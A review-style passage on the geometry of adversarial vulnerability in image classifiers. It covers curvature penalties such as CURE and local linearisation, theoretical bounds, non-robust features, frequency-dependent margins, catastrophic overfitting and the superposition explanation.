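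### Penalising the curvature of the loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) studied the curvature of the loss in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. After they fine-tuned a trained ResNet-18 on DeepFool perturbations, its decision boundary was flatter and farther from the images, and the curvature of its loss had dropped sharply.

They then worked out how loss curvature should affect the margin. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the label, g the length of the gradient and ν the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. If the gradient points in the most curved direction and the loss is well approximated by a quadratic function, the margin is

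(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

With c and g both equal to 1, the margin is 1 for a loss with no curvature and 0.5 for ν = 4. Curvature makes the loss rise increasingly fast, so a smaller perturbation is enough. In practice, the gradient did tend to point towards the most curved direction, with an average cosine between the two of 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after.

Lower curvature could still have been a side effect of adversarial training instead of the reason it works. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature directly, without training on the loss of perturbed pictures. Their method, CURE, adds this term to the loss ℓ:

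‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖₂²

Here z is the vector of the signs of the gradient's entries, scaled to length 1, and h sets the distance over which the gradient should stay constant. They chose this direction because earlier work had found high curvature along the gradient. The term takes two gradient calculations, compared with about ten for the attack in standard adversarial training.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack with an l∞ budget of 8/255. The attack takes 20 small gradient steps and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it.

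| Network and pictures | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE therefore recovered most of the robustness of adversarial training, especially on the larger network. This is good evidence that adversarial training works largely by lowering curvature. The remaining gap of 4 to 7 points may come from effects that a quadratic approximation misses or, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also suggested, from poorly chosen settings.

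### Why a flat boundary can still be fragile

These results seem to contradict Goodfellow's view that networks are fragile because they are too linear. The 2016 finding that fragile networks have nearly flat boundaries does not necessarily conflict with them, although it seems to. The 2016 theorem covers only how many times longer a random or semi-random perturbation must be than the minimal one, and a flat boundary can lie close to the data or far from it.

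The margin formula accounts for Goodfellow's argument. As the curvature ν approaches zero, the margin approaches c/g, so even a perfectly linear loss is fragile if its gradient g is steep compared with the rise c needed. Curvature in the loss shrinks the margin further for the same gradient. A decision boundary that bends towards the data also reduces robustness to perturbations that move sideways, even if its distance from the data is unchanged.

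### Does a smooth loss only hide the gradient?

Many defences have looked robust only because they made gradients useless to the attacker. A method that reshapes the loss is open to the same suspicion, since it might smooth the loss only by making the gradient almost vanish. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness. When they attacked the CURE-trained Wide ResNet with 100 PGD steps instead of 20, accuracy fell only from 41.4% to 41.1%. An attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs instead of computing it left accuracy at 44.5%. If CURE had merely hidden the gradients, this attack should have lowered accuracy more than PGD did.

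Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, gave a more thorough answer from DeepMind, with Fawzi among the authors. They measured how badly a tangent plane can mispredict the loss anywhere within the budget ε:

γ = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)| such that ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Adversarial training against attacks of one or two steps produced a γ of around 10 and 0% accuracy under the strongest attack tested. With four or more steps, γ fell to around 0.1 and accuracy rose to about 46%. A jagged loss hid the gradients in this experiment, so smoothing the loss should make attacks easier to run and robustness tests more reliable.

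Their own method, local linearisation, penalises γ together with the change in loss that the gradient predicts. The sum of these two terms is an upper limit on how much any allowed perturbation can change the loss. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the method reached 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and took 7 hours to train instead of 36 on the same hardware. At 16/255 the advantage disappeared, with every method scoring below 8% under attack. Clean accuracy at that budget was also lower with local linearisation, at 51.2% compared with 64.1% for adversarial training.

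Qin and colleagues also retested CURE. Their strongest attack reduced the accuracy of a published CURE network to 37.6% and that of a published adversarially trained network to 44.5%. When they retrained both with smoother units and a better schedule, the figures were 45.4% and 48.8%. CURE does make networks more robust, but less so than adversarial training.

### Later uses of curvature and universal perturbations

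Low boundary curvature also helps an attacker who can see only the label a classifier returns. Such an attacker can find a point on the boundary, send slightly altered copies and note which ones change the label. If the boundary is nearly flat there, the attacker can estimate the direction perpendicular to it from a modest number of queries. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) introduced qFool, which uses this principle and fooled Google's Cloud Vision service. According to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of such attacks, qFool made smaller changes than the earlier Boundary Attack for the same number of queries, but the published qFool results left out the overall success rate. In *GeoDA* (2020), Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues extended the approach to other norms and worked out how best to divide the queries between rounds.

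Researchers working on defences have mostly tried to reduce the computation that curvature penalties require. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) found that explicit curvature penalties made training about four times slower than normal. *SORA* (2026) describes ELLE, a 2024 method by Rocamora and colleagues that avoids second derivatives. ELLE picks two random points near an image and a third on the line between them, then penalises the difference between the loss at the third point and the value it would have if the loss were linear between the first two. The method is meant to prevent catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of robustness during one-step adversarial training.

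*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports newer measurements that also link more strongly curved boundaries to greater vulnerability, and adds evidence that adversarial training flattens them. It leaves large-scale comparisons across architectures, particularly those with ReLU units, to future work.

Newer algorithms for universal perturbations replace DeepFool with stronger attacks such as PGD, as *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) describes. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines a universal change to images with a universal word substitution in text to make models match the wrong images and captions. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers patches placed on roadside infrastructure by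 an attacker who may not know which model a passing car uses.

### A limit for every classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derived fragility from the data alone. They assumed that a generator produces each picture from a list of d random numbers, drawn independently from a bell curve, and that small changes to the list cause small changes to the picture. Suppose a change of length t in the list moves the picture by at most Lt. If no class covers more than half of the data, then for any classifier the share of pictures with a margin of at most η is at least

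1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²)

For η = 2L this is 83%. No boundary, whatever its shape, can be far from most of the data, because in many dimensions almost all of the bell curve's probability lies within a few units of any set that contains half of it.

This limit was far larger than the margins it was supposed to explain in real networks. If it had been close to them, curvature would hardly matter. On CIFAR-10, with a generator that used 100 random numbers, the theorem implied that at least a quarter of pictures have a margin of no more than 10% of their length. The measured figure for the same quarter was about 0.02% for two normally trained networks and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The limit was therefore about 500 times the measured figure for the normally trained networks and about 50 times that for the adversarially trained one.

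Under the theorem, a classifier gets closest to the limit when its decision boundary is flat in the space of the random numbers, while one that divides that space like a chessboard can be far more fragile.

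## Features as the source of fragility

The curvature results did not explain why training places the decision boundary close to images in a few shared directions and far from them in most others. Researchers at Oxford and MIT, and then LTS4, looked for the reason in the training data.

### Patterns that both classify and mislead

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr used the laboratory's method to find the directions in which the boundary around each class curves most. Moving almost any picture along one of the "frog" directions raised its frog score, and adding mild diamond stripes to a picture of a deer made the network classify it as a frog. They then kept only the components of each picture that lay in the most curved directions. The network could often classify about as well as before using fairly few of these directions, while the flattest directions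 contributed little. When they confined DeepFool to a chosen set of directions, it found small perturbations only if the network also used those directions to classify.

If the same patterns make a network both accurate and fragile, a defence that discards them should also reduce accuracy. Jetley and colleagues shrank pictures to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again before AlexNet, an early deep network, classified them. Accuracy fell from about 58% to 48%. The original DeepFool perturbations changed about 42% of labels instead of all of them. At ten times the length, the perturbations were still largely imperceptible and changed 88% of labels.

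Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave a definition and a more surprising experiment. In a task with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to average zero. It is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly positive. It is robustly useful if

average over x of [min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

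A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. It helps with ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse it.

They perturbed each training picture slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, and recorded that label as correct. A picture of a dog might be labeled "cat" while still looking like a dog. They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their true labels. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a restricted subset of ImageNet.

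| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Wrong label fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will misclassify ordinary dogs, so the accuracy must come from the perturbations. But Gabriel Goh found that when the labels are random, slight traces of the robust features can also match the new labels and account for a little of the accuracy.

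Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features a robust network used. Ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier, so at least part of the fragility comes from the data.

### Measuring the margin at each frequency

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) used minimal perturbations to measure how features position the boundary, which the work described above had not shown. They estimated each image's margin along chosen directions only, using a restricted version of DeepFool.

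The researchers first used artificial data in 100 dimensions, so they knew which direction separated the two classes. That direction had a feature size of 5, and the other 99 contained random noise. A network with ten hidden layers learned to classify the data perfectly. Its median margin was 2.5 along the informative direction and 12.4 when the perturbation could use any combination of the other 99. When the perturbation was limited to three random directions from those 99, the median was 102. The paper's formula places the classes 10 apart, but the margins fit a gap of 5.

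A flat boundary tilted by about 11 degrees from the ideal would give the same ratio of 12.4, and training on a limited number of noisy examples nearly always leaves some tilt. This could explain why the ratio is not larger, even though the noise directions contain no information. Badly chosen directions can also hide the effect, as when the median dropped from 102 to 27.9 for three random directions that could overlap with the informative one.

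Nobody knows the informative directions of photographs in advance, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail. For handwritten digits and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. For CIFAR-10, they were much more even across frequencies.

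To test whether the architecture alone caused this pattern, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the result. For digits and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the frequencies that now held the information, although the new curve did not exactly mirror the old one.

The researchers also removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training pictures. Networks trained on the filtered pictures had large margins at those frequencies and lost only about three percentage points of accuracy on ordinary test pictures. A network already trained on the full pictures changed in the same way after a few more passes over filtered ones, so its earlier boundary had depended on the high frequencies in the training data. A network trained only on ordinary CIFAR-10 labelled 27.5% of filtered pictures correctly, because removing the fine detail pushed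 many of them across its boundaries.

These experiments are good for establishing a cause because they change the data but keep the architecture and training method the same. The absolute margins are less certain. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues chose DeepFool partly because slower attacks generally found very similar perturbations, but later work on SuperDeepFool showed that DeepFool can overstate margins about threefold. To explain these results, that error would have to depend strongly on frequency and reverse when the frequencies were reversed.

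### Why training settles for a small margin

A network that separates classes by a faint pattern will have a small margin along it. This does not explain why a network would use a faint pattern when a stronger one is available.

*Hold me tight!* describes an experiment on this choice, using artificial data with two informative directions. Along one, the classes differed by a small amount ε. Along the other, they alternated in twelve stripes spaced 10 units apart, so boundaries between the stripes would leave a margin of about 5. With ε below 0.2, the network separated the stripes and barely used the small difference. Above 0.5, it abruptly switched to a nearly straight boundary based on that difference, which lost most of the available margin. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suspect that training tends to connect examples of a class by straight paths where possible.

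This revises the laboratory's 2015 explanation, which attributed fragility to inflexible classifiers. In the 2015 example, the linear classifier could only use a faint difference in brightness. The network in the 2020 experiment could learn either pattern but still learned the fragile one.

Adversarial training appears to exploit the same sensitivity. It changes the training images only slightly, and on CIFAR-10 its perturbations contain hardly any high frequencies. Yet training on these images increased the margins most at high frequencies, where the network stopped using features it had relied on before.

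Altering a few training pictures can be enough to change a network's decision boundary locally. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced 100 CIFAR-10 training pictures with versions perturbed by DeepFool and continued training the network. The boundary moved much farther away from those 100 pictures in the direction of the original perturbations, but it shifted far less around 1,000 unaltered pictures. Test accuracy stayed at 90%.

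### What the architecture contributes

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, examined the architecture separately. They generated small grey pictures from the formula

x = εyv + w

Here y is the label, 1 or −1, v is a wave pattern of length 1, and w is random noise perpendicular to v. A flat boundary separates the classes perfectly for any v. Large networks such as DenseNet reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training pictures for every v, but they classified new pictures well only when v had certain frequencies. Logistic regression, one of the simplest linear classifiers, did better.

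Much of the difference came from pooling layers, which shrink a picture by merging neighbouring values. Shrinking makes some frequencies indistinguishable from others, so noise at one frequency can hide the signal at another. When the researchers removed the pooling layers, test accuracy improved and became roughly equal across frequencies.

Training a network for every possible direction would take far too long. They therefore gave each architecture many sets of random weights θ and computed

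G = average over θ of ∇f ∇fᵀ

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the picture. The eigenvectors of G are perpendicular directions that can be ranked by how strongly the untrained network's output responds to them on average. These are the estimated neural anisotropy directions.

The ranking also predicted what a ResNet-18 would learn from photographs. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues inserted a faint code for the correct label into every CIFAR-10 training picture. The network learned the code and did badly on ordinary test pictures when the code lay along the highest-ranked directions, but it did almost as well as usual when the code lay along the lowest-ranked ones. In another test, they reversed the order of the directions in the data, which loses no information. Several networks still fitted the training pictures almost perfectly, but their test accuracy dropped sharply.

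The data therefore determine which patterns can separate the classes, and the architecture influences which of those the network learns. This may be why the margins in the frequency-swapping experiment did not mirror each other exactly. The evidence is strongest for artificial data that a flat boundary can separate, and the paper leaves data with wrong or conflicting labels as an open problem.

### An injected feature that makes training collapse

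If features shape the boundary, adding the right feature should make training fail in a predictable way. Ortiz-Jiménez and a group at Oxford tested this on catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to stronger attacks collapses while accuracy rises on ordinary images and under the one-step attack used in training.

Ortiz-Jiménez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, gave each class y its own simple pattern v(y) and added it to every picture of that class:

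x̃ = x + βv(y)

The pattern's strength, β, is the amount it changes each colour value. They trained networks with the fast gradient sign method at perturbation budgets ε of 4/255 and 6/255, at which robustness does not collapse on unmodified CIFAR-10. When β was much smaller than ε, the network did not use the pattern. When β was much larger, the network could rely on the pattern alone and stay robust, because no allowed perturbation could erase it. When β was close to ε, robustness collapsed to zero.

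They explain that a pattern of this middling strength is not quite enough for a robust classifier. The network has to combine it with harder features of the photographs, and this makes the loss more curved. The one-step attack assumes a nearly linear loss, so it stops finding effective perturbations. Training then no longer penalises the network for relying on the easy pattern, and the network drops the harder features.

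With β at 8/255 and ε at 6/255, curvature at first rose steeply under both one-step and PGD training. It levelled off with PGD, but in one-step training it jumped around the eighth pass through the data and ended about 100 times higher. Accuracy on pictures without the pattern fell after the collapse, as the explanation predicts. As a control, the researchers removed every component of the photographs that overlapped with the injected patterns. The network then did not have to combine the two kinds of feature, curvature stayed low and none of the tested settings caused a collapse.

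Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues think features are the most likely cause of catastrophic overfitting in general, but the evidence is weaker for unmodified pictures. Curvature also rises sharply on these, and removing high frequencies from CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255 from 0% to 47.0%, close to the 49.7% from PGD training on the same pictures. Filtering did not help at 16/255, and they suggest that features that are robust at the smaller budget may not be robust at the larger one. This is plausible, but without an independent way to identify the features, it could explain almost any outcome.

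Changing the training data can also protect against image corruption that no attacker designed, such as blur, noise or bad weather. In *PRIME*, Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021) blended training images with copies altered by random filters, smooth distortions and colour changes. A ResNet-50 trained this way correctly classified 55.0% of corrupted ImageNet images, compared with 38.1% after standard training, and lost no accuracy on clean images.

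### Linearity in the weights

DeepFool linearises a network in its input. Ortiz-Jiménez's later work concerns linearity in the weights θ, around their starting values θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇_θ f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

A network that is linear in this sense can still have a strongly curved decision boundary, because the gradient ∇_θ f may depend on the picture x in a complicated way. According to *Deep learning* (2021), a review of statistical theory, the linear approximation has given the most complete results so far on why networks that fit their training data perfectly can still do well on new data. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) examines how far such results apply to real networks.

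Ortiz-Jiménez (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, used the same approximation to edit models that handle both pictures and text. Suppose that extra training on one task changes a model's weights by τ₁, and extra training on another changes them by τ₂. Adding both changes to the original weights can improve the model on both tasks, while subtracting one can make it forget the corresponding task. In a model that is exactly linear in its weights, the effects on the output add up:

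f(x; θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇_θ f · τ₁ + ∇_θ f · τ₂

Even when a model is linear in its weights, adding τ₂ can spoil the answers on the task that produced τ₁, unless ∇_θ f · τ₂ is close to zero on that task's inputs. Ortiz-Jiménez calls this separation weight disentanglement. It arises during pre-training. Fine-tuning a linearised model strengthens it and improves the edited models. As in the margin experiments, the aim is to find which directions affect which inputs, but here the directions are in weight space.

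### Explanation or new name?

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) argues that adversarial perturbations reflect how networks make decisions, since they are easy to compute, transfer between networks and resemble one another across images. It also acknowledges that researchers have left the definitions of robust and non-robust features vague.

This vagueness can make the theory circular. If a non-robust feature is anything a small perturbation can reverse, then adversarial perturbations reverse non-robust features by definition. But the experiments tested claims that could have been false. The network trained on relabelled pictures could have done no better than guessing, and swapping the frequencies could have left the margins unchanged.

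The theory also does not cover some adversarial examples. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not transfer to other networks, and training on them does not produce a good classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial vulnerability can have causes besides non-robust features.

It is also unclear what the useful non-robust features are. The 2020 essay *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* accepts that they are more than quirks of one training set, because they help to predict the labels of new pictures. But in the relabelling experiment, the test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures, so traces of how people took or processed the photographs could also have helped to predict the labels.

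Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that adversarial examples arise from how a network represents features. A layer with n units has only n perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than n features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the overlaps cause little interference, but an attacker can activate many. If 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1 and the attacker raises each of them by 0.1, each contributes only 0.01, but together they make the target appear to rise by 1. This is similar to Goodfellow's argument about tiny pixel changes, applied to features inside the network.

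Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it, except for a dip when features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. But these networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so how the features overlap probably matters too.

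For larger networks the evidence is indirect. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time, on versions of ResNet-18. The autoencoders worked better on the more robust versions, and Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition. The laboratory's findings suggest another possible reason. If adversarial training makes a network stop using some features, the layer has fewer to represent, so the autoencoders could work better even if overlap between features did not cause the fragility.

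Gorton and Lewis also suggest that the perturbations in the relabelling experiment contain interfering combinations of useful features, which a new network can learn from. Removing superposition from a real network and measuring its margins would help to decide between the theories, but they have no method for doing so. Superposition cannot be the only cause of fragility, because the linear classifier in the laboratory's 2015 example was fragile even though it had no hidden layer in which features could overlap.
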